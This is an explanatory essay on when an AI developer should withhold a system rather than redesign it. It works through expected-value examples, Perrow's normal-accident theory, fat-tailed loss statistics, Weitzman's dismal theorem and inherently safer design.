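# When to Withhold an AI System Rather Than Redesign It: Decisions Under Catastrophic Tail Risk

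## The choice between redesigning a system and withholding it

Withholding an AI system means keeping it inside the organisation that developed it, temporarily or permanently. Redesigning it means changing the system or its safeguards to reduce the chance or size of harm so that the developer can release it. When a product turns out to be dangerous, engineers and regulators usually favour redesign, and they are usually right, as with a car that has faulty brakes. The choice is harder when a system is nearly always beneficial but carries a small chance of enormous harm. Even a redesign that removes most of the danger can leave enough to outweigh all the system's benefits. AI developers faced this choice over finished models in 2026, but the reasoning is older and owes much to a sociologist who studied reactor accidents.

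### Options and expected values

A developer with a finished system can release it as it is, redesign it and release the result, or release it only to selected users or for selected uses. It can also withhold the system, either permanently or until better safeguards or better evidence exist. Withholding in this sense still lets the developer's own staff use the system. Full withholding bars internal use as well, which matters if a catastrophe could start inside the company. The boundaries between these options are not sharp. For example, a release to a dozen vetted laboratories is much closer to withholding than to a public launch.

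Residual risk is the danger that remains after the best feasible redesign. A redesign is feasible only if the developer knows how to make the changes and the product would still be worth having afterward. A developer who waits for a safeguard that nobody can yet build is temporarily withholding the system.

Comparing the options takes two ideas from probability theory. A probability distribution gives each possible outcome a probability, and the probabilities add up to 1. The expected value of an option is the average of its outcomes, weighted by those probabilities: a ticket that pays 1,000 one time in a hundred, and otherwise nothing, has an expected value of 10. On this measure withholding is right only if every feasible redesign is worth less than not deploying. Write B for the benefit of a given redesign, p for the chance of catastrophe that it leaves, L for the loss in a catastrophe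 and V for the value of not deploying. The condition is then

B − pL < V, for every feasible redesign,

and the same must hold for releasing the system unchanged and for a restricted release. The word "every" makes the case for withholding hard to prove, since one good redesign is enough to defeat it. On the other side, the comparison is with V and has nothing to do with the old design. A developer who shows that the new version is ten times safer than the old one has answered a different question.

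### A worked example

Suppose a system yields a benefit of 100 if the developer releases it as it is and 90 if the developer redesigns it first, because the safeguards make it less useful. Withholding it yields 0. A catastrophe subtracts 200,000 from whatever benefit the system brings. The developer does not know which of three states of the world it is in.

| State of the world | Probability | Release as it is | Redesign and release | Withhold |
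|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless either way | 0.9990 | 100 | 90 | 0 |
| Catastrophe unless redesigned | 0.0009 | −199,900 | 90 | 0 |
| Catastrophe either way | 0.0001 | −199,900 | −199,910 | 0 |
| Expected value | | −100 | 70 | 0 |

Releasing the system unchanged carries a total catastrophe risk of 0.001, so its expected value is 100 − 0.001 × 200,000 = −100. After the redesign, catastrophe is possible only in the third state, so the expected value is 90 − 0.0001 × 200,000 = 70. With these numbers, the developer should redesign the system and release it.

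Releasing the redesigned system is worth exactly as much as withholding it when 90 − 200,000p = 0, which gives a break-even probability of catastrophe of p = 0.00045, or about 1 in 2,200. Withholding is better if the third state is more probable than that. The second state, with its probability of 0.0009, has no effect on this choice. It matters a great deal to the choice between the old design and the new one, where the developer gives up 10 in benefit to avoid an expected loss of 180.

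The share of the risk a redesign removes is therefore a poor guide to whether the developer should release the system. Suppose both catastrophe probabilities were ten times as high, at 0.009 for the risk the redesign removes and 0.001 for the risk that remains. The redesign would still remove nine tenths of the risk, but its expected value would be 90 − 200 = −110, and the developer should withhold the system. If both probabilities were 0.0004, the redesign would remove only half the risk, but its expected value would be 90 − 80 = 10, and the developer should release the redesigned system.

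The same calculation applies to restricted release. Suppose the expected harm of a full release exceeds its expected benefit. If the developer admits only a tenth of the users, and this cuts both the benefit and the chance of catastrophe to a tenth, the expected harm still exceeds the benefit, though by a smaller amount. Restricting such a release is better than withholding it only if the restriction reduces the danger proportionally more than the benefit, for instance by keeping out the few users who would cause the harm.

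All this assumes that someone knows the probabilities. The economist Frank Knight, in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), used "risk" for chances that people can measure, as an insurer does with house fires, and "uncertainty" for those they cannot. The later term "deep uncertainty" describes situations in which no single set of probabilities can be defended. Dick Piccard's *Book Review* (2011), a course text at Ohio University, retells an example from the physicist Richard Feynman. Managers of the early Space Shuttle programme put the chance of catastrophic failure on a mission at 1 in 100,000 or better, while engineers and technicians closer to the equipment put it at 1 in 100 or 1 in 200. In the third state, the redesigned system is worth 88 on the managers' number and −910 on the more hopeful of the engineers' numbers. The break-even probability lies between the two groups' estimates,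 so the decision depends on which group one believes. The loss of 200,000 is also more precise than a real estimate would be, because where losses are fat-tailed, with rare extremes dominating the total, even the average loss from a catastrophe is hard to estimate.

### Perrow's answer: abandon, restrict, or tolerate and improve

The problem arose in energy policy a generation before it arose in AI. In 1979 Philip Handler, a former president of the US National Research Council, asked whether a very small probability of a very large catastrophe is more or less acceptable than a near-guarantee of a few casualties every year. He was comparing nuclear power with coal, according to a 1985 review of *Normal Accidents* in the *Columbia Journal of Environmental Law*. The accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, happened the same year that Handler posed the question.

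In Piccard's account of Three Mile Island, two pumps in the secondary cooling system stopped. Emergency pumps started, but they were blocked by valves that had been left closed after maintenance two days earlier. A relief valve then opened and stuck. A light on the control panel showed that the signal to close it had been sent, so the operators thought it was closed. It stayed open for 140 minutes and let out a third of the core's coolant. All four failures occurred within the first thirteen seconds. The industry responded with new training, better equipment and a modified design. Charles Perrow called these changes "useful, if minor, steps" in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island*.

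Perrow, a sociologist at Yale, thought this kind of redesign missed the cause. *Normal Accidents* (1984) traced such accidents to two properties, interactive complexity and tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that separate failures can combine in ways that nobody planned for and operators cannot at first understand. Tight coupling means that the effects spread quickly, with little slack and no time to think. A system with both properties will eventually have such an accident. Perrow wrote in the 1999 edition that "it is normal for us to die, but we only do it once," and he called these accidents "normal" in the same sense, because they are inevitable even if they are rare.

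Perrow argued that more safeguards do not solve this, because each adds parts and connections. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) gives the example of the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan, where in 1966 a piece of zirconium fitted as an extra safety feature broke off and stopped the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. Better organisation is limited too, because tight coupling requires central control, so that nobody upsets the sequence, while complexity requires operators who are free to improvise when something happens that the manual doesn't cover. Perrow granted that quality control, training and experience would help, but held that they "will not be sufficient". In the terms of the example, he was claiming that some systems have a third state that no redesign can empty.

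Piccard reports that Perrow thought safer reactor designs, with slower responses and looser coupling, were very likely possible. But some risk would remain, partly because of physics. Fission products go on decaying after the chain reaction stops, on nearly the same timetable in every power reactor, so the plant must remove an enormous amount of heat for days. This is a much better argument for a residual risk than the general observation that complex systems fail.

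Perrow did not think inevitable accidents alone justified giving up a technology. He charted technologies by their net catastrophic potential and the cost of alternatives. He would abandon nuclear power and nuclear weapons, which he rated high in catastrophic potential with low-cost alternatives. He would restrict a neighboring group that included some marine transport and DNA research. He would tolerate and improve the rest (chemical plants, air traffic control, mining and highway safety). He closed the book with the same advice as a set of orders, which CAIDA's *normal accidents* slide quotes: "abandon this, it is beyond your capabilities; redesign this, regardless of short-run costs". The third order was to regulate, however imperfectly.

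The two axes correspond roughly to the two sides of the expected-value comparison. Catastrophic potential is the chance of catastrophe times its size, and the cost of alternatives is what society loses by going without the system. Suppose a harmless substitute could supply 80 of the 90 units of benefit in the example. Releasing the redesigned system then adds only 10 units, and the break-even probability falls from 0.00045 to 0.00005. The third state's probability of 0.0001 now exceeds that threshold, so the developer should withhold the system even though the system itself hasn't changed.

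Perrow called his weighing of risks "impressionistic" and did not calculate expected values. He distrusted cost-benefit analysis for pricing everything in dollars and ignoring who bears the risk. An ordinary risk assessment counts fifty road deaths across a state the same as fifty deaths in a town of a hundred, though the second destroys a community. He gave most weight to bystanders and future generations, who neither chose the risk nor gain much from it. These are fair complaints about expected value, but an impressionistic chart can soon prove wrong. Perrow had put chemical plants among the systems to tolerate and improve, and he expected bystander deaths from them to normally number in the hundreds. In December 1984, about half a year after his book came out, the gas leak at the Union Carbide plant in Bhopal killed some 2,000 people at once and perhaps 8,000 more later.

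### The critics

Engineers raise the objection most relevant to withholding. Dulac and colleagues call Perrow's conclusion that some systems should not be built "overly pessimistic" because redundancy is the only engineering remedy he considered. They agree that redundancy adds complexity, but argue that designers can also simplify a system by replacing a hazardous material, removing unnecessary parts, or loosening the coupling. They point out that air traffic control is safe because its designers split the airspace into sectors and kept aircraft well apart. Designers also don't have to foresee every accident. They can put lifeboats on a ship, for example, without knowing all the ways it might sink.

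This objection directly undermines the word "every", because if Perrow examined only one family of redesigns and found it inadequate, he did not show that all of them fail. But the objection is weaker than it sounds. The same paper concedes that designers choose complex, tightly coupled systems because they often do more and run more efficiently, so a simpler version may give up part of the benefit. It also describes the Space Shuttle, whose external tank had shed foam during liftoff for two decades while every attempted fix failed, so the people deciding whether to launch had no working fix even if a better design was possible in principle.

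A rival school studied organisations that run dangerous operations with few accidents, such as aircraft carriers. *High reliability organizations* (2019) lists the school's advice, which includes redundancy, decentralised authority, a strong safety culture and learning from near misses. Dulac and colleagues criticise this school more than they do Perrow. They argue that the operations it studied were fairly simple and loosely coupled, and that the staff knew almost everything technical about them, so we can learn little from their good record about systems that nobody fully understands.

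Andrew Hopkins argues in *The limits of normal accident theory* that the theory covers very few accidents, has ill-defined concepts and is of little use for policy. *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* points out that no accident-free record, however long, rules out a future normal accident. Perrow (2011), writing after the Fukushima disaster, still held that such accidents are inevitable in complex, tightly coupled systems. He may well be right, but a developer with a break-even probability of 1 in 2,200 needs to know whether to expect the accident once in a hundred deployments or once in a million, and the theory does not estimate that rate. It is useful for identifying where a third state is likely to exist.

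The *Columbia* review found Perrow's economics thin. Perrow wrote that solar power or safe coal-fired plants have no catastrophic potential, and he left ordinary pollution out of his count of victims. But a society that gives up reactors and burns coal instead gets that pollution. The value of not deploying a system is therefore not automatically zero, and it can be negative if the substitute does steady harm.

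### When not to build

Computing researchers were late to consider whether to withhold a system, and they mostly considered smaller harms. In *When the Implication Is Not to Design (Technology)* (2011), Baumer and Silberman addressed researchers in human-computer interaction, whose papers usually end with advice for future designs. They proposed three tests: whether a low-tech or no-tech approach could work as well, whether the technology could cause more trouble than the situation it is meant to improve, and whether it solves the actual problem or only a version that a computer can handle.

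In one of Baumer and Silberman's everyday examples, a network of temperature sensors tells a gardener where to plant tomatoes. The neighbours could do the same, and asking them leaves no broken sensors to dispose of. The first test is a small-scale version of Perrow's cost of alternatives, and the second compares the technology with its absence, as the general condition does. The third test, whether the system solves the right problem, has no counterpart in the running example, which assumes a benefit of 100. If the system solves the wrong problem, that figure is too high and so is the break-even probability. Baumer and Silberman were not against technology, and they titled one of their closing sections "Don't Stop Building".

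By 2020, machine learning researchers had taken up the question of whether to build some systems at all. Barocas, Biega and colleagues (2020) held a conference session in Barcelona, *When Not to Design, Build, or Deploy*, because they thought their field had worked mainly on fixing models and seldom discussed refusing to build them. Moratoria on facial recognition were the main issue under debate at the time. That summer, in *What I Won't Build*, Rachael Tatman (2020) told language researchers that whether to build a system at all matters more than whether it is equally accurate across groups.

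The abstract by Barocas and colleagues is a single page and consists largely of questions, some of which cannot be answered with a table of expected values. One is who decides, since an engineer may flag a project as unacceptable but people higher up usually make the decision. Another is what comes after a refusal, which may be permanent or last only until rules exist. In *Catalog of General Ethical Requirements for AI Certification*, Corrêa and Mönig (2024) suggest termination as the only requirement for any system at the "unacceptable" risk level of the European Union's AI Act. Their rule depends on legal category and includes no step at which the developer compares redesigning the system with not deploying it.

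## Fat-tailed harm and what it does to averages

The running example assumes that every catastrophe causes a loss of 200,000. Real catastrophes vary in size, so the expected-value comparison should use their average loss. People can estimate that average from experience for some kinds of harm, but for others it depends mostly on events that have not happened yet. Under some widely used models, it is infinite.

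### The Pareto law

Body weight is thin-tailed and wealth is fat-tailed. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014) points out that nobody weighs more than ten average adults, but one person can be richer than the poorest two billion. Thin-tailed harm, such as deaths from falls, adds up from many separate events, whereas the largest event in a fat-tailed harm can do more damage than all the others combined.

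The simplest fat-tailed model is the Pareto law, which gives the probability that a loss X exceeds some size x:

P(X > x) = (x_m/x)^α, for x of at least x_m.

Here x_m is the smallest loss the law covers and α is the tail exponent. Losses ten times as large are 10^α times rarer, which means a hundred times rarer at α = 2, ten times at α = 1 and about five times at α = 0.7. In a thin tail, the probability of large losses falls much faster. If losses follow an exponential distribution with an average of 1, a loss above 10 occurs about once in 22,000 events and a loss above 100 effectively never occurs.

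To get the average, multiply each loss by its probability density, which is αx_m^α/x^(α+1), and integrate from x_m to infinity:

mean = ∫ αx_m^α x^(−α) dx = αx_m/(α − 1).

The average loss is finite only if the tail exponent α is above 1. Dividing losses into tenfold bands (1 to 10, 10 to 100 and so on) shows why. At α = 1.5, each band adds about a third as much to the average as the band before it, so the total is finite. At α = 1, losses in each band are ten times larger and ten times rarer than in the band before, so every band adds the same amount and, with no upper limit on losses, the average is infinite. Below 1, each band adds more than the one before, so the average is also infinite.

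Suppose the losses from catastrophes in the running example follow a Pareto distribution with a minimum of 100,000. When the exponent α is 2, the average loss is 200,000, as before. Only α changes in the table. The redesigned system's benefit stays at 90 and its residual catastrophe probability stays at 0.0001.

| Tail exponent α | Average loss in a catastrophe | Break-even probability | Value of redesigning and releasing |
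|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 200,000 | 0.00045 | 70 |
| 1.5 | 300,000 | 0.00030 | 60 |
| 1.2 | 600,000 | 0.00015 | 30 |
| 1.1 | 1,100,000 | 0.00008 | −20 |
| 1 or below | infinite | 0 | negative without limit |

The developer should release the redesigned system if the tail index α is above 1.125 and withhold it if α is lower. Distinguishing an α of 1.2 from one of 1.1 would take data on several hundred catastrophes, because the standard error of the usual estimate is roughly α divided by the square root of the number of extreme events.

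The developer also cannot learn the average from a long run of small losses. If α = 1.1 and the smallest loss is 1, the true average is 11, but half of all losses are below 1.9. Losses above 1,000 occur about once in 2,000 incidents, yet they make up half of the average. A developer who has recorded 200 incidents has a 90% chance of having seen none that large. In that case, the expected recorded average is about 5.5, half the true figure, and the developer would see nothing wrong in the data. At α = 0.7, the recorded average never settles and jumps each time a new largest loss arrives.

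### Exponents for epidemics, cyber losses and reactor accidents

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) lists biological and cyber weapons among the harms that frontier AI could enable. Statisticians have measured the tails of epidemics and cyber losses that occurred without AI. A common method, the Hill estimator, uses only the largest events. It divides the size of each by the size of the smallest in that group, averages the logarithms of these ratios, and takes the reciprocal of the average to estimate α.

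The best-known estimate for epidemics comes from Cirillo and Taleb's *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020), which covers 72 epidemics that each killed more than 1,000 people, from the plague of Athens in 429 BC to the first months of COVID-19. The median death toll was 76,000 and the average was 4.9 million, which shows how much a few events dominate. They fitted the tail to the deadliest third, epidemics with more than about 200,000 deaths, and got an exponent of about 0.62. Because ancient death tolls are often guesses, Cirillo and Taleb repeated the fit 10,000 times with every figure shifted by up to 20%, and another 10,000 times with up to seven epidemics left out. The exponent stayed below 1. However, the estimate rests on only about 25 events, and its range at two standard errors extends to about 1.7. Cirillo and Taleb concede in a footnote that more data could make the average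 finite.

Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, reanalysed the same 72 epidemics and found that a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the death toll follows a bell curve, fits them equally well. A log-normal has a finite average. The power law was competitive with the log-normal only for the 21 largest epidemics, and its exponent kept rising as Corral raised the cut-off, as expected if the true distribution were log-normal.

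This is a strong objection to the claim that the average is infinite. But a decision-maker who accepts the log-normal that Corral fitted still cannot use the average of past epidemics without adjustment. With deaths capped at the 2020 world population, that curve has a mean of about 14 million deaths, nearly three times the average in the data.

Cyber data are more plentiful. *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks* (Maillart and Sornette, 2008) covers 956 thefts or leaks of personal data between 2000 and 2008. For events with more than about 70,000 stolen identities, the tail exponent was 0.7, give or take 0.1. It barely changed over the period, even though the number of events per year grew enormously, and it was similar across businesses, universities, government agencies and hospitals. With an exponent that low, total losses grow faster than the number of events, because a longer record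 is more likely to include a very large breach. However, the paper measures losses in stolen identities, which have no fixed monetary value.

Later work on financial losses points the same way. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024) reports exponents of 0.6 to 0.7 from two studies of cyber losses. In the newest study, *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (2026), Henderson, Solomko and colleagues estimate how often a cyber catastrophe far larger than any yet seen should occur. Only a handful of events since 2020 had cost more than a billion dollars, too few to fit a distribution, so they used a language model to sort insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 and found more than 150 smaller events that had each hit several organisations at once. A power law was plausible, with events ten times as large being five to seven times less likely, which corresponds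 to an exponent of about 0.7 to 0.85. Extrapolating, they expect an event costing $100 billion to $250 billion about once in 206 years. That estimate depends on measuring events by their number of victims instead of their dollar cost, and on extending the power law to a hundred times the largest event in the claims data.

Reactor accidents have even lower exponents. Chen and Wang cite 0.6 to 0.7. *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015) gives 0.4, which matches a record in which the largest accident makes up 60% of all the damage. The same paper concludes that even a tail this fat doesn't account for the worst accidents. Once a radiation release passes a certain size, it tends to grow out of control, so a curve fitted to smaller accidents will underestimate the largest ones. This runaway growth resembles Perrow's tight coupling. Statisticians call such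 outliers "dragon kings", a term used in the title of Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette's study of nuclear accidents, *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015).

Exponents below 1 are common in this literature but not universal. In Chen and Wang's survey, the exponent for earthquake losses ranges from 0.6 to 1.5. For banks' operational losses, from causes such as fraud and system failure, it ranges from 0.7 to 1.2 across eight lines of business and is statistically significantly below 1 in only two. An exponent near 1 is therefore a reasonable starting assumption for harm that spreads through networks or populations, but it would be a poor one for an AI system whose failures hurt one user at a time.

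### What is known about AI losses

The data needed to estimate a tail exponent for AI harm barely exist. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) uses the MIT AI Incident Tracker, which covers about 1,500 incidents and rates each on ten kinds of harm. The ratings are ordinal, so they rank harms by severity but don't measure how many times larger one harm is than another, which is needed to estimate an exponent.

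The two best-known public collections, the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor, rely on volunteers' submissions and clusters of news stories. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) warns that AI harms are systematically underreported. The main obstacle to estimating the tail is the shortage of large incidents. Analysts fit the tail only to those, so missing small ones would matter little.

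Some researchers draw on loss records from neighbouring fields. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), which designs insurance for AI agents, compares its severity scale with known losses from ransomware, software outages and payment failures. It explicitly does not use those records to estimate how often AI agents will cause claims.

Carpenter and colleagues think the problem is more fundamental than missing data. The standard insurance model adds up a random number of events, each with a random loss, so it needs a distribution of losses. Drug regulators can supply one because they know what liver damage is and how large the resulting losses are, even when they don't know how often a new drug will cause it. For frontier AI, nobody can list all the possible events. Carpenter and colleagues propose that teams write detailed catastrophe scenarios and that underwriters then attach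 probabilities and losses to them, as US insurers already do for imagined terrorist attacks. This would identify some events that nobody had imagined before, but it would not measure the tail of the loss distribution.

Insurers have to price the average loss, so their behaviour is informative. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that most AI risk currently falls under older cyber and liability policies written without it in mind, and that insurers have begun to write exclusions. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusion clauses. Some insurers explicitly cover faults such as invented answers or a model that grows less accurate over time. Others use standard wording that excludes any loss "arising out of" generative AI. The comparison uses insurers'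 public statements, so the contracts may cover less.

Both groups worry most about correlated failure. Three companies supply the underlying models for more than 80% of deployments, according to Trout and colleagues, so one defect could cause losses at thousands of firms on the same day. This is a problem for insurance, which works by pooling risks that mostly don't cause losses at the same time. For the largest scenarios, such as biological weapons or loss of control over an AI system, they expect ordinary insurance to fail and suggest government backstops or an insurer owned jointly by the developers. Trout (2025) had already argued in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that such an insurer is unlikely to form unless governments require it.

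An exclusion does not prove that a tail is fat. Insurers also exclude risks that are merely new, and both reports have the same lead author, who works for a company that underwrites AI. The reported trend in severity, from invented refund policies among the worst incidents of 2022 to wrongful-death suits in 2025, is also ambiguous. The largest loss on record rises over time when losses are fat-tailed, but it also rises when more people use a technology for more serious things.

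Perrier (2025) tries to derive the tail from theory in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*. In the model, a control parameter, perhaps computing power or the intensity of attacks, fluctuates at random. The system stays safe, with zero loss, until the parameter crosses a critical threshold. The system then jumps to a new state, and the loss is a power of the distance past the threshold. Perrier concludes that the losses have a Pareto-like tail.

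Perrier's argument works if losses are greatest right at the threshold and shrink beyond it, because almost any smooth distribution of the parameter then produces a power law. If losses instead grow with distance past the threshold, which seems more natural for computing power, they follow a power law only if the parameter already does, so the argument assumes its conclusion. His proof begins with shrinking losses, but his final formula uses growing ones. No data support the model, but it does give a mechanism to look for, since a developer who found such a threshold would have reason to fear a fat tail before seeing any large loss.

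### Weitzman's dismal theorem

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman gave a reason to expect fat tails even where the underlying process has thin ones. His subject was warming, but the argument applies to any risk whose scale people must estimate from limited evidence.

Uncertainty about how widely outcomes vary can make extreme outcomes much more likely. If outcomes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the probability of an outcome more than 6 above the average is about one in a billion. If there is a one-in-ten chance that the standard deviation is really 3, that probability rises to about 1 in 440.

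*Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) sets out the theorem in a compact form. Let C be future consumption after all damage, as a fraction of today's. People value consumption according to the utility function

U(C) = C^(1−η)/(1 − η),

where η is a positive number that sets how quickly an extra unit becomes more valuable as people grow poorer. The extra unit is worth C^(−η), so at η = 2 it is worth four times as much to people whose consumption has halved. The amount that people today would give up for one more guaranteed unit in the future is the expected value of C^(−η), multiplied by a discount factor β for the delay. With Y as the natural logarithm of C, and f(y) as its probability density, that amount is

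β ∫ e^(−ηy) f(y) dy, over all values of y.

Catastrophes correspond to large negative y, where e^(−ηy) grows exponentially. If Y follows a bell curve with a known spread, f(y) shrinks faster than the exponential grows, and the integral is finite. But people have to infer the spread from n past observations. Averaging over the possible spreads turns the bell curve into a distribution with a power-law tail of order n + k, where k reflects what they assumed before seeing the data. A power law shrinks more slowly than an exponential grows, so the integral diverges. This implies that people today should give up an unlimited amount for one guaranteed unit.

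The Pareto average is finite when α exceeds 1. Here the average diverges at every exponent, because each further fall in y multiplies the harm instead of adding to it. More evidence raises n and thins the tail, but no finite amount of evidence removes the divergence. Weitzman kept the average finite by setting a minimum level of consumption, D (for "death"). The average then grows without limit as D approaches zero, so it depends mainly on D, which nobody knows how to set.

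A developer could not use this to decide whether to release an AI system. If the scale of the possible damage were uncertain in this way, no finite benefit would justify release. But a world without the system also has catastrophes of uncertain scale, so V, the value of not deploying, would also be negative without limit, and comparing B − pL with V would give no answer.

### Replies to the theorem

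William Nordhaus replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that the theorem holds only under special conditions. It requires both a fat tail and a utility function in which the value of an extra unit of consumption rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. A society with such preferences would sacrifice almost everything to avoid an arbitrarily small chance of losing everything, and real societies don't do this. If the value of an extra unit levels off, the integral is finite however fat the tail. Nordhaus's point is hard to dismiss, though how people respond to remote catastrophes may partly reflect neglect rather than preference. How much weight tiny probabilities of vast losses deserve is a question for decision theory.

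John Horowitz and Andreas Lange made a more technical objection in *Cost–Benefit Analysis under Uncertainty*. The theorem gives the value of only the first tiny guaranteed unit, and later units are worth less. Suppose people today set aside an amount t that is certain to reach the future. Future consumption then can't fall below t in any state of the world, so the next unit is worth at most t^(−η). With η = 2 and t equal to 1% of today's consumption, that limit is 10,000, which is large but finite. The best amount to set aside is therefore less than everything.

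This answers the claim that society should spend without limit, but it depends on a transfer that survives the catastrophe, such as a food store that nothing can destroy. An AI developer can rarely offer one. A safeguard usually makes the catastrophe less likely but doesn't help the victims if it happens anyway.

Antony Millner's *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks* sorted the objections into those that deny the theorem's relevance to cost-benefit analysis, those that deny the fat tail, and those that question the utility function. He considered the objections to the utility function the most damaging. That function comes from people's choices at ordinary levels of consumption, but the theorem depends on how the function behaves near zero consumption, where nobody has observed any choices. Another function could match it at ordinary levels and still assign extinction a finite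 loss.

Someone still has to put a number on how bad extinction would be, and the result will be sensitive to that number. But the theorem can no longer settle a decision about a particular system by itself. Weitzman's first step, that uncertainty about scale fattens a tail, still holds because it doesn't depend on anyone's utility function.

### The objection that the world is finite

A simpler objection to every infinite average here is that harm has an upper limit, and any such limit, however high, makes the average finite. An epidemic cannot kill more people than are alive, and an accident cannot destroy more wealth than exists.

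The objection is correct, and Cirillo and Taleb built it into their method. They capped deaths at the 2020 world population of 7.7 billion, transformed the data so they could fit an unbounded tail, and then converted the result back. The cap made the average toll finite, but at 7 million deaths it was still more than 40% higher than the raw record's average of 4.9 million.

In some fields, recorded losses come close enough to the maximum possible loss that it can be estimated from the data. In *Statistics of Extremes for the Insurance Industry*, Albrecher and Beirlant (2025) look at yearly flood losses in Germany from 1980 to 2013. The losses follow a Pareto law up to a point, but those in the fifteen worst years are smaller than the law implies. From that deviation they estimate a maximum yearly loss of 0.28% of the value of the country's buildings, a figure insurers can use. Nobody has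 comparable data for AI, where the worst recorded losses are so far below any conceivable maximum that the data would look the same with or without a cap.

The average then depends on where one puts the cap. Suppose losses follow a Pareto law with α = 0.7 and a minimum of 1, and any loss above the cap is counted as equal to it. The average is 24 with a cap of 1,000, 208 with a cap of a million, and 1,668 with a cap of a billion. Each of these thousandfold increases in the worst case raises the average eight- to ninefold, and experience of ordinary losses doesn't help in choosing a cap.

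In the running example, the smallest catastrophe is 100,000 and the exponent is again 0.7. If the worst catastrophe is ten times as large as the smallest, the redesigned system has a value of 47 and the developer should release it. If it is a hundred times as large, the value is −19 and the developer should withhold the system. The decision changes when the worst catastrophe is about 59 times the smallest. The size of the world limits losses only at a far higher level, so the objection helps only a developer who can show that something in the system or its surroundings would cap them much lower.

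## What redesign can and cannot change about the tail

A redesign can make incidents rarer, limit how large they can grow, or make safeguards less likely to fail at the same time. A drop in frequency is the easiest improvement to see, because ordinary failures provide the data. When losses are fat-tailed, limiting the size of incidents can be much more valuable, but some of the worst harms can't be limited this way.

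### Rarer incidents and smaller ones

Expected loss is the expected number of incidents multiplied by the average loss in each. Making incidents ten times rarer therefore cuts expected loss tenfold, whatever the tail looks like. What a cap achieves depends on the tail. Suppose losses follow the Pareto law with a smallest loss of 1, and some feature of the design stops every loss at L. The average loss is then the area under the curve P(X > x) from 0 to L:

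E[min(X, L)] = 1 + ∫₁^L x^(−α) dx = 1 + (L^(1−α) − 1)/(1 − α).

The leading 1 is the contribution from the range 0 to 1, since no loss is smaller than 1. At α = 0.5 the formula simplifies to 2√L − 1, so the average grows with the square root of the cap. At α = 1 the formula becomes 1 + ln L.

| Tail exponent α | Average loss, cap of 10^9 | Average loss, cap of 10^5 | Reduction from the lower cap |
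|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63,245 | 631 | 100-fold |
| 0.7 | 1,668 | 103 | 16-fold |
| 1 | 21.7 | 12.5 | 1.7-fold |
| 1.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0.2% |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | almost none |

At α = 3, the cap hardly matters because losses near it almost never occur. Below about 0.75, a range that covers most of the estimates for epidemics, cyber losses and reactor accidents, the lower cap reduces expected loss more than a tenfold drop in incidents does. At α = 0.5, lowering the cap 100-fold has the same effect as the tenfold drop; at α = 0.7, the cap must be lowered about 2,000-fold. The two changes may not be equally hard to make.

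A large improvement can still leave a system that nobody should release. In the running example, the smallest catastrophe is 100,000, the exponent is 0.5 and the worst case is a billion times the smallest. Reducing the worst case ten-thousandfold cuts the expected harm a hundredfold, but the redesigned system is still worth about −6,200. The developer should release it only if the worst case is no more than 25 times the smallest catastrophe. If the worst case stayed at its original size, the chance of catastrophe would have to fall about 7,000-fold to justify release.

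A cap on losses also has to be reliable. If the cap of 10^5 fails in 1% of incidents, and losses in those incidents can reach 10^9, the average loss at α = 0.5 is 1,258, about twice what it would be if the cap never failed.

### Removing the hazard instead of guarding it

Chemical engineers learned from experience to prefer caps. A 1974 explosion at a plant in Flixborough, England, inspired the engineer Trevor Kletz to give a 1978 lecture called "What You Don't Have Can't Leak". AIChE's *Apply Inherently Safer Design Concepts to Existing Facilities* calls the lecture the first clear account of inherently safer design, which means removing or shrinking a hazard where possible instead of managing it. Designers can substitute a safer material, keep less of the dangerous one, use it in a milder form or simplify the process. Dynamite, which Alfred Nobel made in 1867 by soaking nitroglycerine into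 an inert carrier, is an example of a milder form.

Kletz thought that the Bhopal disaster could have been far smaller. The gas that leaked was an intermediate, which the plant made only to turn into something else, and storing it was convenient but unnecessary. If the plant had used the gas as fast as it made it, the worst leak would have been a few kilograms from a broken pipe instead of a hundred tons from a tank, according to Chemical Processing's *Trevor Kletz and Inherent Safety*. Within a year, many companies had reduced or eliminated their stocks of hazardous intermediates.

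The alternative is what Ellis, in *Making Facilities Safer by Design*, calls "bolt-on" protection, which can and does fail. NIOSH, the US workplace safety institute, has the same preference. Its *Hierarchy of Controls* ranks eliminating the hazard first, followed by substituting something less dangerous, engineering controls such as barriers, administrative controls such as work rules, and finally protective equipment. NIOSH adds that elimination and substitution work best at the design stage, when they may also be the simplest and cheapest options.

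Once an AI model is finished, its developer can still easily add input and output filters, rules for users and human review, but these are all in the lower part of the ranking. To eliminate the hazard, the developer has to either withhold the model or remove the dangerous capability from it, and removal is hard to verify.

To cap a loss, the developer must control some quantity that the loss cannot exceed. An AI agent that makes payments from an account holding $10,000 cannot lose more than $10,000 of its owner's money. But a million such agents with the same defect could lose $10 billion in a day, so the developer would need to limit the total across all agents as well as the amount in each account.

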